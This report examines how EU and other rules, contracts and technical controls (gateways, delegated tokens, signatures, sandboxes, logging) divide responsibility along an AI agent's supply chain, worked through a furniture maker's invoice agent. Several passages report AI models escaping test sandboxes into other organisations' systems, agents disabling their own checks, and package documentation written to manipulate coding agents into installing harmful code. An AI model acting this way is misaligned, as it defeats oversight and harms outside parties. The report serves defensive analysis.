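If a vendor has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. It is hard to predict how this will work for agents, because a vendor may swap the model or add tools every few weeks, and it isn't obvious which of those changes would be significant.

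EU law already gives the AI Office sole charge of systems whose model and software come from the same company or group, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and some financial services. National authorities supervise most of the rest. In the invoice example, the AI Office would supervise the model provider, and an Irish authority would supervise the vendor and the furniture maker. If the model provider had also built the agent, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the agent, but still not the furniture maker. Fortune (2026) reported that in July the EU was adding 38 people to the AI Office to monitor AI companies.

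### Reporting an incident

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report them to the authority of the country where they happened, or to the AI Office if it supervises the system. Under the definition quoted in the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73, an incident is serious if an AI system "directly or indirectly" led to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Misdirecting €4,200 would almost certainly not qualify.

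Suppose instead that an employer uses a recruitment agent, which would be high-risk, and that the agent rejects qualified applicants of one nationality because an outside tool misreads their certificates. The employer notices on 1 March and tells the agent's provider. *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (SpringLex) requires a report as soon as the provider has established that the system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. The report is due by 16 March at the latest, because the final deadline is 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

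The provider needs the tool's records from the days in question to find the cause, but these belong to the tool's owner. Schnurr notes that Article 73 obliges providers to cooperate with the authorities but puts no equivalent duty on their suppliers. The provider can rely only on its agreement under Article 25, if it has one. Logging rules don't get it the records either, because they require a provider to keep only logs under its control.

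The Commission's draft guidance makes the test of causation easier to meet by accepting an indirect link, which the law firm Latham & Watkins illustrates with an incorrect medical analysis by an AI system. A provider wouldn't have to prove which component failed, only that the agent's output probably contributed to the harm. But somebody still has to suspect the agent, and if the employer puts the rejections down to a weak set of applicants, the reporting deadline never starts to run.

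A model provider has a similar difficulty under Article 55, because the definition concerns harm from an AI system and the provider may never learn what someone else's system did with its model's output. The code of practice addresses this duty, which the Commission's 2025 draft leaves out.

Article 73 was not postponed, but it has little practical effect before December 2027. It binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until then.

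### Cutting off access to an interface

When an AI system presents a serious risk, EU market surveillance law lets an authority seek help from companies that did not build it. If nothing else would be effective, the authority can order that content be removed from an "online interface" or that a warning be displayed there. If that order is ignored, it can require internet service companies to restrict access to the interface, and can ask a relevant third party to carry out the restriction. The July amendments gave the AI Office the same powers over the systems it supervises.

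A cloud host or a registry could therefore receive an instruction about an agent for which it is not itself responsible. It is less clear whether an authority could use the power against a tool server. The definition on EUR-Lex (2024), the EU's official law site, covers software that gives "end users access to the economic operator's products". The web page where the furniture maker's staff use the agent fits this definition well, but a tool server that only other programs call fits it less well. A regulator could still argue that people reach the tool through their agents.

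### The Commission's inquiries and the research exemption

The first prominent test of the Act's enforcement involves model providers. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had escaped from test environments and entered other organisations' systems. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In October the Commission asked them for more information (Yicai, *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查*, 2026). Formal investigations could open as early as December and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

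Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act exempts "research, testing and development" of systems and models not yet on the market. Lawmakers and legal experts who spoke to MLex (2026) questioned whether the law needs an update to cover technology still in testing.

The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as something a developer sets out to do in order to learn how a system performs its intended purpose. An agent that accidentally reaches a stranger's live server doesn't fit that definition well, even though it is operating outside the laboratory. The Commission may have a stronger case if a company ran the test on a model it had already released, because the company's duties on cyber security and incident reporting would apply to that model anyway. The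 Commission can also point to the code of practice. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the code's risk assessments as informing decisions about whether a provider may develop a model in the first place, which suggests that supervision should begin before release, although the code is voluntary and can't extend the Act.

Any fine would go to public funds, and the organisations whose systems the models entered would have to seek compensation under other laws.

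### Software security and defective products

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether or not they involve AI. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any severe security incident and any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then take due care when they build in other people's components, including open-source ones, and must tell a component's maintainer about any flaw they find in it.

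This is more useful than Article 73 for an agent's dependencies, because it applies whether or not the agent is high-risk and even if nobody has been harmed. But the reporting duty is about attacks. A vendor that ships the ledger connector in its product would probably have to report a wrong account number planted by an intruder, but would not have to report one that the volunteer introduced by mistake. The law also covers a hosted service only if a product needs it to work and the product's manufacturer designed it or is responsible for it, so an independent document-reading service would usually fall outside.

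Open-source projects get special treatment. A "steward" is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and do some reporting, but they don't face fines. A volunteer who works alone and earns nothing from the software is neither a steward nor a manufacturer, so the company that puts the volunteer's code into a product is responsible for it.

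The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act overlap on security. Lawmakers confirmed in the July amendments that a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's security requirements, as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers them.

The Product Liability Directive governs compensation, and EU countries must apply it to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without requiring the injured person to prove negligence. The manufacturer of a defective component that caused the harm can also be liable if the main manufacturer built the component in or agreed to its use. Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that sells a product containing it is not.

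The furniture maker could not claim under the Directive, because only individuals can. They can claim only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for things used purely for work. Someone whose personal agent wiped their family photographs might have a claim against the agent's manufacturer. A business that paid the wrong person has to rely on its contracts and national law.

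### Banks and their technology suppliers

Financial regulation comes closest to solving the problem of unseen suppliers, though only for financial firms. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, a bank must keep a register of its technology contracts. Those contracts must include terms such as help during incidents and, for important services, inspection rights and an exit plan. The bank remains fully responsible to its regulator whatever it outsources. European supervisors can also oversee the most critical suppliers directly, and in November 2025 they named the first 19, including the largest cloud companies.

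These rules respond to dependence on outside suppliers. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) cites European supervisors' figures of 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, 29% of which (about 980) came from failures at third parties. It also cites a European Central Bank finding that 82% of the critical functions banks had outsourced to external suppliers would be difficult or impossible to move to another supplier. A contractual right to leave a supplier is less useful for those functions.

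International rules are heading the same way. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervisors, published principles on third-party risk in December 2025. The principles have no legal force until national authorities adopt them. Singapore's financial regulator held a consultation on the subject in 2026, which also has no legal force.

The furniture maker benefits only indirectly from any of this. Its bank must know and test the bank's own technology suppliers, but the furniture maker's agent is not one of them. Even if European authorities directly supervised the vendor's cloud host to protect its banking customers, the furniture maker would still have no right to see an audit.

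### Singapore's framework and the American position

Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks in advance, make people accountable for it, use technical controls and inform its users. It also recommends that they agree on responsibilities with outside parties, including suppliers of models and tools. The framework addresses an agent's supply chain more directly than the AI Act does, and it applies to an invoice agent as much as to a recruitment agent. But it is voluntary, so a tool supplier that ignores it faces no penalty, and a small customer has little power to make the supplier follow it.

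The United States has no general federal law that divides duties along an agent's supply chain. California's law on the most capable models applies to their developers, not to tool suppliers. Another Californian law, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It doesn't specify which of those parties should pay.

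Gaps in US law have tended to favour suppliers. Gardhouse and colleagues note that US software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto users, which works badly when users lack practical control.

BSA, a trade association of business software companies, proposes matching duties to roles. Its *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* distinguishes developers, integrators and deployers. BSA argues that laws should give each company only the duties it can carry out with the information it has, because a duty over things outside its control would be unworkable.

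This principle is sensible, but BSA's three roles leave out the tool supplier. Only the document-reading company knows how often its software misreads a number, so by BSA's own reasoning it should have duties too. The principle is also weak in cases like the split €16,000 invoice, where each company could truthfully say that it saw nothing wrong. If each party's duties cover only what it can see, someone also needs a duty to combine the information from all of them.

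BSA compares its roles with those in privacy law, which distinguishes "controllers", who decide why and how to use personal data, from "processors", who handle it for them. European privacy law also requires a processor to have a contract with the controller. If the processor brings in another processor, it must pass on the same data protection duties by contract, and it stays liable to the controller if the second processor fails to meet them. These rules are a working legal model for a chain of suppliers, but they cover only personal data. They may well apply to the document reader already, because bills often contain people's names and contact details.

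### What contracts can and cannot shift

Contracts can fill many of these gaps. The furniture maker could ask its vendor for advance notice of any change to a tool, copies of logs within a day of a request, a phone line staffed at night, and compensation for wrong payments. The vendor could ask the same of the document-reading company. No law prevents them from agreeing to such terms for an agent that isn't high-risk.

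Compensation is usually limited. Suppose the firm pays the vendor €200 a month, the vendor pays the document reader €30 a month, and each supplier limits its liability to twelve months' fees, as many standard terms do. If the document reader misreads the timber merchant's account number and the €4,200 is permanently lost, the firm can recover at most €2,400 from the vendor, and the vendor can recover at most €360 from the document reader.

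| Party | Pays out | Recovers from its supplier | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture maker | €4,200 | €2,400 | €1,800 |
| Vendor | €2,400 | €360 | €2,040 |
| Document-reading company | €360 | Nothing | €360 |

The company that made the mistake bears less than a tenth of the loss. If the fault had been in the open-source connector, the vendor would have recovered nothing, because open-source licences normally disclaim all liability. This may be fair, since a service that costs €30 a month can't insure every payment its customers make. But it gives the party best able to prevent the error little financial reason to spend more on preventing it.

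Companies cannot use a contract to remove some legal duties. Schnurr concludes that a supplier within the scope of Article 25 of the AI Act cannot agree with its customer to waive its duty, although they can decide how to fulfil it. A manufacturer can't use its terms of sale to escape liability to an injured person under the Product Liability Directive, and a bank can't sign away its responsibility under DORA. In these cases a contract can settle who ultimately pays, but the regulator or the injured person can still pursue the party that the law holds responsible. The AI Act does let companies allocate duties differently by contract when one company puts its own name on another's high-risk system.

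A contract also binds only those who sign it, and the furniture maker has no contract with the volunteer, the receiving bank or the stranger who got the money.

### The invoice agent under EU law

The table applies these rules to the Dublin version of the invoice case as of early December 2026. It assumes that the agent is not high-risk and that the connector accidentally sent the €4,200 to the wrong account. It also draws on EU payments law, which since October 2025 has required euro-area banks to compare the payee's name with the account number before a transfer.

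| Party | Main legal duty | Gap in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture maker (deployer) | Support staff's understanding of AI; protect personal data | No right under the AI Act to suppliers' logs or to notice of changes |
| Agent's vendor (system provider) | Warn authorities of dangers to health, safety or rights; report exploited flaws in any software product it sells | A wrong payment triggers neither duty |
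| Model provider | Give the vendor information about the model; report serious incidents if the model has systemic risk | No duty to know which tools the vendor connects |
| Cloud host | Keep its service secure and report significant incidents under EU network security law | The service worked normally, so there is nothing to report |
| Document-reading company | Follow its customer's instructions on personal data and report data breaches | Article 25 would not apply to this agent even after 2027 |
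| Volunteer | None under the AI Act or the Cyber Resilience Act | No obligation to warn users or repair the fault |
| Bank | Check the payee's name; make reasonable efforts to recover a transfer sent to a wrong account number | Usually not liable if it paid the account number it received |
| Card service | Refund charges that the firm did not authorise, unless the business contract says otherwise | A mistaken charge under the firm's own credentials may well count as authorised |

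The bank's duty to check the name against the number is the only duty here that could have stopped the payment. The bank would have found that they didn't match and sent back a warning, but a person or program would then have had to heed it. If the vendor had set up the agent to carry on after such warnings, the money would still have gone, even though the bank had met its legal duty.

After that, the stranger has the clearest obligation, because someone who receives money by mistake generally has to return it. The stranger has no part in the agent's supply chain. If the bank can't get the transfer back, it must, on written request, give the furniture maker the information it has so that the furniture maker can bring a claim. The furniture maker can then sue, but this may well cost more than €4,200.

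## Where can rules be enforced along the chain?

In the Dublin case, only the bank had a legal duty that could have stopped the €4,200 payment. But the payment also depended on several other organisations and programs, and the parties could agree to add checks at any of them without waiting for a law. Each has different information, so a check that is easy at one may be impossible at another.

### Seven places to refuse an action

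The model provider can block a response, close an account or train its model to refuse certain requests. It receives the text of the bill but no list of the firm's real suppliers, so it can't tell whether an account number is right. A provider may also loosen its model's safeguards on purpose. Vuksan (2026), in *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads*, points out that OpenAI had weakened its models' refusals for the security test that two of them escaped in July, which left the sandbox, a closed environment for running software, as the main defence.

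The agent software has the most information about the task and can block a tool call or hold it for a manager. However, it can't observe what happens inside the tools, only what they return, and an agent that can run commands on the same machine may be able to change or switch off the checks.

A gateway between the harness and the tools reads the name and inputs of each call. Like the single checkpoint described earlier, it can refuse a call or keep a running total for each invoice, but it can't observe what happens inside a hosted tool. It can also remove data the tool doesn't need.

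The tool server has the call, any access token that came with it, and its own records. The document reader can reject a smudged bill, for example, but it has no information about what else the agent is doing or why. Under the July rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a server that uses access tokens must refuse any that are meant for a different server. The authorisation scheme is optional, though, so a server that accepts calls from anybody also complies.

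The identity service issues the tokens and can refuse to issue one. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, it establishes who the caller is and what permissions the caller has, while the tool server checks whether the token is valid there and whether the server's own policy allows the call. The identity service normally doesn't receive the agent's call to the tool server, so it can't check how the agent uses its permission.

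The cloud host or the vendor can block connections at the network boundary to any address outside an approved list. Unless the operator decrypts encrypted traffic, a check there can use only its destination, time and volume. Even with decryption, the check can't establish whether the firm owes a payment.

The registry can act before anyone installs the software. It has the package's files and the publisher's account, and it can reject an upload or withdraw a release, but it doesn't know which firms will give the package access to their ledgers. It may also not act until after the package is published. Vuksan reports that researchers attributed more than 2,000 RubyGems uploads in May 2026 to OpenAI agents. RubyGems, a registry for the Ruby programming language, removed more than 500 of the packages as malicious. OpenAI says its agents were doing harmless tasks.

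Different faults therefore call for checks in different places:

| Fault | Where someone could refuse it | Why other checks would probably pass it |
|---|---|---|
| The connector replaces a supplier's account number | The bank, by comparing the payee's name with the account | The number has a valid format and the amount matches the bill |
| The agent splits a €16,000 invoice | A gateway that adds up payments for each invoice | Each payment service receives only half |
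| An attacker publishes a harmful release of the connector | The registry, or the vendor's installer | Later calls come from the right agent with valid tokens |
| The document reader sends copies of bills to a stranger | The network boundary around the reader's own servers | The firm gets a correct answer to a normal request |

### Machine-readable policy

A machine-readable policy is a rule that a program can check against each request. For example, the furniture maker might want its agent to pay only approved suppliers and to ask a manager once payments on one invoice exceed €5,000.

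1. The finance director writes the rule in ordinary language and decides who may change it.
2. An engineer at the vendor turns it into code for a policy engine, a program that tests requests against rules. Open Policy Agent is a widely used open-source example.
3. A second person runs the code on past payments, including some that it ought to refuse. The vendor then loads it into the gateway, where the model's output can't alter it.
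4. When the agent tries to pay the timber merchant, the gateway looks up the facts that the rule needs, such as the payee, the account number and the amount already paid on the invoice.
5. The policy engine returns an answer to allow, refuse or hold the payment, and the gateway carries it out.

Mistakes in the second step are easy to miss. If the engineer's code compares each payment, rather than each invoice's total, with €5,000, the agent can split a bill as it did with the €16,000 invoice. Standards don't yet help much with this step. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards. It proposes rules for agents' access but leaves out how to turn a task in ordinary language into a list of permissions.

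The finance director also has to decide what happens when the check is unavailable. If the gateway "fails closed", it refuses everything until the policy engine is working again, and the timber merchant may be paid late. If it "fails open", payments continue without a check, and an attacker who can crash the policy engine can evade the rule. A compromise is to let the agent keep reading the ledger but hold all transfers. The gateway could also use a stored copy of the rules for an hour or so, but the copy wouldn't contain the latest payments, so it couldn't enforce the limit per invoice. The firm should choose in advance, because a vendor whose gateway has failed may prefer to keep its customers' agents running.

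### The November 2026 evaluation

Even if the gateway works, a supplier's reply can go missing after the gateway has approved a payment. Waghmare and Sufi tested how their own program, the Open Process Control Plane (OPCP), handles this problem. OPCP sits between an agent and its suppliers. For each call, it removes any data that the task's specification doesn't list and checks the caller's authority. It then rules out every supplier that fails any of seven conditions, such as having an active contract, working normally and being cleared for that type of data. It chooses one of the remaining suppliers and records the outcome.

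The main experiment used scripted requests and simulated suppliers, with no language model. It covered 12 kinds of situation, most of them faults, in 50 variants each. Waghmare and Sufi ran all 600 variants under OPCP and three comparison programs, for a total of 2,400 trials. The first comparison program followed the same cautious approach as OPCP, the second ("retry-all") went to the next supplier after any error, and the third ("stop-all") gave up after any error.

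When a supplier clearly refused a request, OPCP turned to another one and completed all 50 trials, with the action carried out once in each. Stop-all completed none. Timeouts were harder because the supplier might have acted even though no reply arrived. In all 50 trials where the supplier had acted, retry-all reported success but repeated the action with a second supplier, while OPCP stopped and reported that the outcome was unknown. In the 50 trials where the supplier had not acted, retry-all completed every request safely, and OPCP completed none straight away.

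Neither program could tell these two situations apart, because no reply arrives in either case. An invoice agent will sometimes pay late if it follows OPCP's approach and sometimes pay twice if it follows retry-all. Paying late usually costs less, but for something like an urgent safety alert, a firm might reasonably prefer a duplicate to a delay.

OPCP never caused two different suppliers to carry out the same action. But in all 50 trials where it retried a request with a supplier that didn't recognise repeats, the supplier carried out the action twice. So a gateway can't prevent double payment alone. The bank also has to recognise a second order with the same reference as a repeat.

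In another 60 trials, Waghmare and Sufi forced OPCP to quit partway through a request and then restarted it. All 60 ended with a report of success, but in 25 the action had happened more than once. Twenty of these came from the 30 trials in which OPCP kept its records only in memory. The other five came from the 30 in which it saved them to disk, and all five involved a supplier that didn't recognise repeats.

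The researchers also switched off five of OPCP's safety mechanisms, one at a time. Some of its 43 existing tests failed each time, but for two of the mechanisms only two tests failed.

These results show how OPCP, running on one computer, handles faults that its developers selected, but not how often such faults occur in practice or whether an agent would do its work more safely. The cautious comparison program matched OPCP on every fault outcome, so a firm could probably get the same protection from standard parts.

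OPCP recognises a repeated request only by its reference. If the outcome of a payment is unknown, a model might plan the payment again under a new reference, and OPCP would treat it as a new payment. To prevent this, the harness has to keep the original reference. The experiment did not test this case. An agent with its own bank credentials could also bypass OPCP by going directly to the bank.

### Delegated access

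One way to prevent such a bypass is to give the agent no lasting credentials, only a narrow token for each task. Many services use OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a program act for someone without having that person's password. Its ordinary permissions are broad, such as "make payments". *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) defines an extension that can specify a single payment, with its amount, payee and account number.

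Suppose the furniture maker's bank supports this extension, and the furniture maker has told the bank that the agent may pay approved suppliers up to €5,000 per invoice.

1. The harness asks the bank's identity service for permission to pay €4,200 to the timber merchant's account.
2. The identity service compares the request with the firm's broad permission. If the request goes further than that, the service refuses it or sends a prompt to a manager's phone.
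3. The service issues a token that contains the payee, account number and amount. The token works only at the bank's payment service and expires after ten minutes.
4. The harness sends the transfer order with the token. The payment service checks that the token is genuine, current and meant for it, then compares the order with the details inside. It refuses an order for €4,300, or one to a different account.
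5. The payment service can exchange the token for a "transaction token", which the bank's internal systems accept only for this transfer.

A thief who stole the token could use it only to pay the timber merchant, and only for ten minutes. These limits also make it less urgent to cancel tokens in an incident. But the expiry time doesn't limit how often the agent can use the token, so the agent could pay the merchant twice within the ten minutes unless the bank marks the token as used.

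The token might not have prevented the loss of the €4,200. If the faulty connector had supplied the wrong account number before the first step, the token would have authorised the transfer to the stranger. To prevent this, the identity service would have to take the number from a source the connector can't change, such as a list of suppliers that the firm has filed with the bank.

Kasselman and colleagues add a rule that human approval must reach the identity service, which then issues the permission. A click on "approve" in the agent's own window is not enough, because the identity service has no proof that it happened.

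The Model Context Protocol covers part of this. A client must name the tool server it wants a token for, and the server must not pass that token on to another service. But according to Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations*, a token can be tied to one server only if the identity service supports this. The authorisation rules also don't apply to tool servers that run on the agent's machine and communicate directly with the agent. Those servers take their credentials from the machine's settings, and the ledger connector may well be one of them.

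Permissions can also grow during a task. When a server refuses a call for lack of permission, the client should request a new token that combines the old permissions with the missing ones. This avoids repeated requests, but after several rounds the agent may have far more access than its current step needs.

Narrow permissions are harder to maintain when one supplier calls another. If the document reader sends difficult bills to a second company, it should exchange its token for a new one instead of forwarding the original. The second company may still be unable to tell whose agent started the request. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) found that existing standards had no consistent way to show who is acting for whom. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (IETF, 2026) identifies a similar gap in transaction tokens, which carry too little information about the agent for services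 to apply detailed rules. Both propose solutions, but they are drafts. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which an IETF working group had adopted by September, isn't a finished standard either.

### Verifying components

A narrow token does not make the software that uses it trustworthy. To judge whether it is, the vendor can check the software's components, usually with signatures, fixed versions and an inventory.

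When the volunteer releases a new version of the connector, they can sign it with a secret key. The vendor's installer checks the signature with the matching public key. To keep the version from changing, the vendor uses a lock file that records the fingerprint, or digest, of the connector and every nested package. If anyone changes a file, its digest no longer matches and the installer rejects it. The vendor also lists every component of the agent in an inventory, often called a software bill of materials.

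| Check | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature | Someone with the key signed exactly these files | That the signer is honest, still controls the key or wrote safe code |
| Same version number | The label hasn't changed | That the files or their nested packages are the same |
| Same digest | The files are identical to the approved ones | That the approved files were safe, or are free of flaws found since |
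| Component in the inventory | Whoever made the inventory recorded it | That the list is complete or the component harmless |

If the volunteer accidentally introduced the wrong account number, the release would still pass every check, because its signature would be valid, its digests would match and its inventory entry would be accurate. These checks are better at catching files that someone altered after release. The inventory is most useful once somebody reports the fault, because the vendor can then look up which customers have the bad release without searching every machine.

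Records of these checks can also be misleading. Waghmare and Sufi generated 160 possible records of a switch from one supplier to another. OPCP's validator accepted four. One of those was consistent but contained no test cases, so it was no evidence that the new supplier worked.

None of these checks is available to the customer of a hosted service, who never receives the files.

### NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform

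The chipmaker NVIDIA combined several enforcement points in its Open Agent Safety Platform, which it launched on 28 September 2026 after several AI companies reported agents breaking out of test environments. OpenShell, which is open-source software, runs the agent, and Sentry monitors it from separate hardware. NVIDIA (2026) compares this approach to that of web browsers, which became safer once they isolated each page from the rest of the computer instead of trusting its code.

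OpenShell blocks all access by default and grants only the permissions that a declared task needs. As NVIDIA explains, it keeps the agent in a sandbox that limits which files and programs it can reach. Outside the sandbox, a "supervisor" checks outgoing requests and controls access to credentials. Another component manages the sandboxes and their policies, and a "policy prover" checks that a policy doesn't exceed the organisation's limits.

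Sentry runs on a BlueField-4, a processor that handles a server's network traffic and works separately from the server's main software. In the full design, this processor is on the server's only path to the model. Sentry decrypts the agent's traffic and checks requests against policy rules, according to NVIDIA's *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (2026). It also inspects the memory of the agent's environment and compares the running software with approved digests and inventories.

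NVIDIA says Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds. An agent cut off from its model can't plan another step, but any transfer it has already sent will continue. The millisecond figure measures how fast Sentry acts after it detects a problem, not how many problems it detects.

More than 100 partners signed up at launch. By 1 December, NVIDIA listed CrowdStrike, IBM, Palantir and ServiceNow among OpenShell's adopters, though adoption doesn't show that the controls work.

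Vuksan considers the design sound but incomplete, because permission to install a package does not show what the package contains. In the July escape, OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw in a package proxy, a server that supplied them with software. The proxy was inside the test boundary because the models were supposed to use it, so a rule about who may use it would not have stopped them.

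Attackers have also begun writing for agents. In a campaign that Vuksan's company, ReversingLabs, links to a North Korean group, they designed package documentation to convince AI coding assistants more than human developers. In one case, a coding agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus added a harmful package to a cryptocurrency project.

Vuksan wants someone to inspect every file before an agent uses it. ReversingLabs, a launch partner, sells this kind of inspection and so has a commercial interest in the argument, but the argument still seems right. NVIDIA's own head of security has written that teams must verify the source and integrity of the tools and components their agents use. Sentry can check software against an approved inventory, but somebody has to decide what to approve.

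Inspection can also fail. In early 2025, ReversingLabs found harmful models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, packed in a type of archive that the site's scanner couldn't open. Certification may not close this gap. Vuksan notes that AIUC-1, a prominent standard for certifying agents, treats scans of model files for harmful code as supplementary and requires checks on suppliers only as far as the model provider. An agent could therefore meet the standard without anyone having examined the company that reads its bills.

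### The arithmetic of layers

Every check misses some bad actions, so the usual advice is to use several checks. Suppose three checks run in turn on 10,000 bad actions, and each misses 10% of those that reach it. If their misses are independent, 1,000 actions get past the first check, 100 past the second and 10 past the third, which is a combined miss rate of 0.1%.

If all three checks rely on the same signal, they miss the same 1,000 actions, so the combined miss rate is still 10%.

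Real systems probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 actions contain a false fact that all three checks accept, and each check independently misses another 500 of the remaining 9,500, or about 5.3%. All three checks would then miss the 500 actions that contain the false fact, but only one or two of the others.

| How the three checks are related | Bad actions missed, out of 10,000 |
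|---|---|
| Fully independent | 10 |
| Half of each check's misses are shared | About 501 |
| All rely on the same signal | 1,000 |

In the middle case, a fourth check with the same blind spot would barely change the total, and removing the blind spot would help far more.

The invoice agent could easily have this weakness. The gateway's policy, the manager's approval screen and the ten-minute token might all use the account number the connector supplied. If that number is wrong, the payment will pass all three checks, even if different companies run them. The bank's check of the payee's name is more independent because it uses the receiving bank's record of who owns the account. Calling the merchant also works, provided the phone number doesn't come from the same bill.

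The arithmetic also understates the risk from attackers. A 10% miss rate is an average over many kinds of bad action, and an attacker who finds a kind that gets through can keep using it.

### Conflicting policies, delay and cost

When several organisations enforce rules, some of the rules will conflict. If the furniture maker allows payments up to €5,000 and the vendor stops any payment above €3,000 to a new account, the stricter rule applies by default, because any party in the chain can block a payment. This is usually safe, but the furniture maker may struggle to find out who blocked its payment. Applying the stricter rule also doesn't work when the rules require opposite actions, for example if a privacy policy requires the document reader to delete a bill after 30 days and a contract requires it to keep the bill for a year.

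When rules conflict, someone has to decide in advance which takes priority. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) proposes a software layer that settles such conflicts between a hospital's agents, for instance by putting clinical outcomes before administrative costs. A hospital can impose these priorities because it has authority over its own departments, but a furniture maker has no such authority over its bank.

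NVIDIA's policy prover can find some conflicts before a policy takes effect. If an organisation sets a ceiling of €5,000 and someone drafts a policy that allows €8,000, the prover should detect the conflict. But it can't tell whether €5,000 is a sensible ceiling. Comparisons between companies are harder. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that there is no standard way to compare two detailed permission requests, because each service defines its own terms. For example, permission to write may include permission to read at one service but not at another.

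Automated checks add little delay. In Waghmare and Sufi's timing tests, OPCP typically took about 0.15 milliseconds per call with one supplier, 1.4 milliseconds when it scored 128 suppliers to find the best, and 5.5 milliseconds for a transaction with 256 ledger lines. These times exclude network delay, which may well be longer than the checks, but waiting for a busy manager's approval will take much longer than either.

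Unnecessary holds are therefore likely to be the larger burden. If the firm makes 1,000 legitimate payments a month and each of three independent checks wrongly holds 1% of them, about 30 payments will wait for a person to review them. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about five hours a month. Three checks that rely on the same signal would hold only ten payments, but they would protect the firm no better than one check.

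Central administration also has drawbacks. Prakash and colleagues simulated their full governance framework in small, medium and large healthcare organisations. The framework reduced incidents by 56–63% compared with no governance, but about 80% of the benefit disappeared if the organisation stopped partway through introducing it. The central overhead also grew faster than the number of agents. The simulation used assumed underlying rates, so the percentages are not measurements from real hospitals.

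Some checks also need equipment the deployer doesn't own. Sentry requires NVIDIA hardware, so the furniture maker would depend on its vendor and cloud host to provide it. Vuksan argues that buyers should be able to connect inspection tools of their choice and run them on equipment they already have. For a firm this size, a phone call before the first payment to a new account would probably be a better use of money than a third automated check of the account number.

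## What must be logged and shared so that someone can see the whole?

If every check accepts the wrong account number and the Dublin firm's €4,200 goes to a stranger, somebody has to find out where the number changed. Until then, the vendor doesn't know which program to repair and the firm can't safely pay its next bill. Most of the parties keep records of their own part in the payment, and an investigator has to compare those records to explain the error.

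### One payment, eight sets of records

Suppose again that the fault lies in a new release of the ledger connector. The bill and the firm's ledger both contain the right account number, but when the connector looks up the purchase order, it returns a wrong account number. The model then copies that number into the transfer order in its next output. The table shows what each party would plausibly have on file.

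| Party | What its records contain | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture maker | The bill, the ledger entry, the bank statement | Which program changed the number |
| Agent's vendor | Tool calls and results, if it keeps them; the installed version of the connector | What the connector read in the ledger; whether the money arrived |
| Model provider | The text sent to the model and the text it returned, for a limited time | Which of two account numbers was right |
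| Cloud host | Machines started, connections made, data volumes | What the data meant |
| Document-reading company | The bill and the fields it returned | Everything after its reply |
| Volunteer | The public code and its history of changes | Who installed the release, and what it did there |
| Bank | Payee's name, account number, amount, time, any warning about the name | Which bill the firm meant to pay |
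| Card service | The €60 delivery charge | Everything about the transfer |

The vendor comes closest to explaining what went wrong. If it kept full results, its log contains the right number from the document reader and, a moment later, a wrong one from the connector. The error could still have come from the ledger, because the log doesn't include what the connector read there. The firm can rule that out by checking the ledger, provided nobody has edited the entry since. The volunteer's code history shows the change that caused the fault, and the bank confirms where the money went. A full explanation therefore requires records from four parties.

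The bank's record also matters because a program's own log may be wrong about what happened outside it. When Waghmare and Sufi tested their gateway program, they kept a separate ledger of everything the simulated suppliers had done. Without it, two payments could have appeared in the program's log as a single success message. A real vendor has no such ledger, so it must ask the firm for its bank statement.

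### Joining the records

The usual way to join records from different systems is to pass a shared identifier with every call. Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines a format for this.

1. When the bill arrives, the harness creates a random 32-character identifier for the task and a shorter one for the current step.
2. It sends both with its call to the document reader, normally in a header.
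3. The document reader logs them, along with a new identifier for its own step. If it calls another company, it passes on the task's identifier and its own step's.
4. An investigator later collects every entry with the task's identifier and uses the step identifiers to work out which step called which.

The trace breaks wherever someone fails to pass on the identifier. The standard also lets a company discard outside identifiers and start a new trace, which is a sensible precaution against untrusted data. The company then needs to keep a record matching the old identifier to the new one. Banks are unlikely to log a customer's software headers, but a euro transfer has a reference field of up to 35 characters. The harness could put the task's identifier there so that the firm can match each line of its bank statement to a task.

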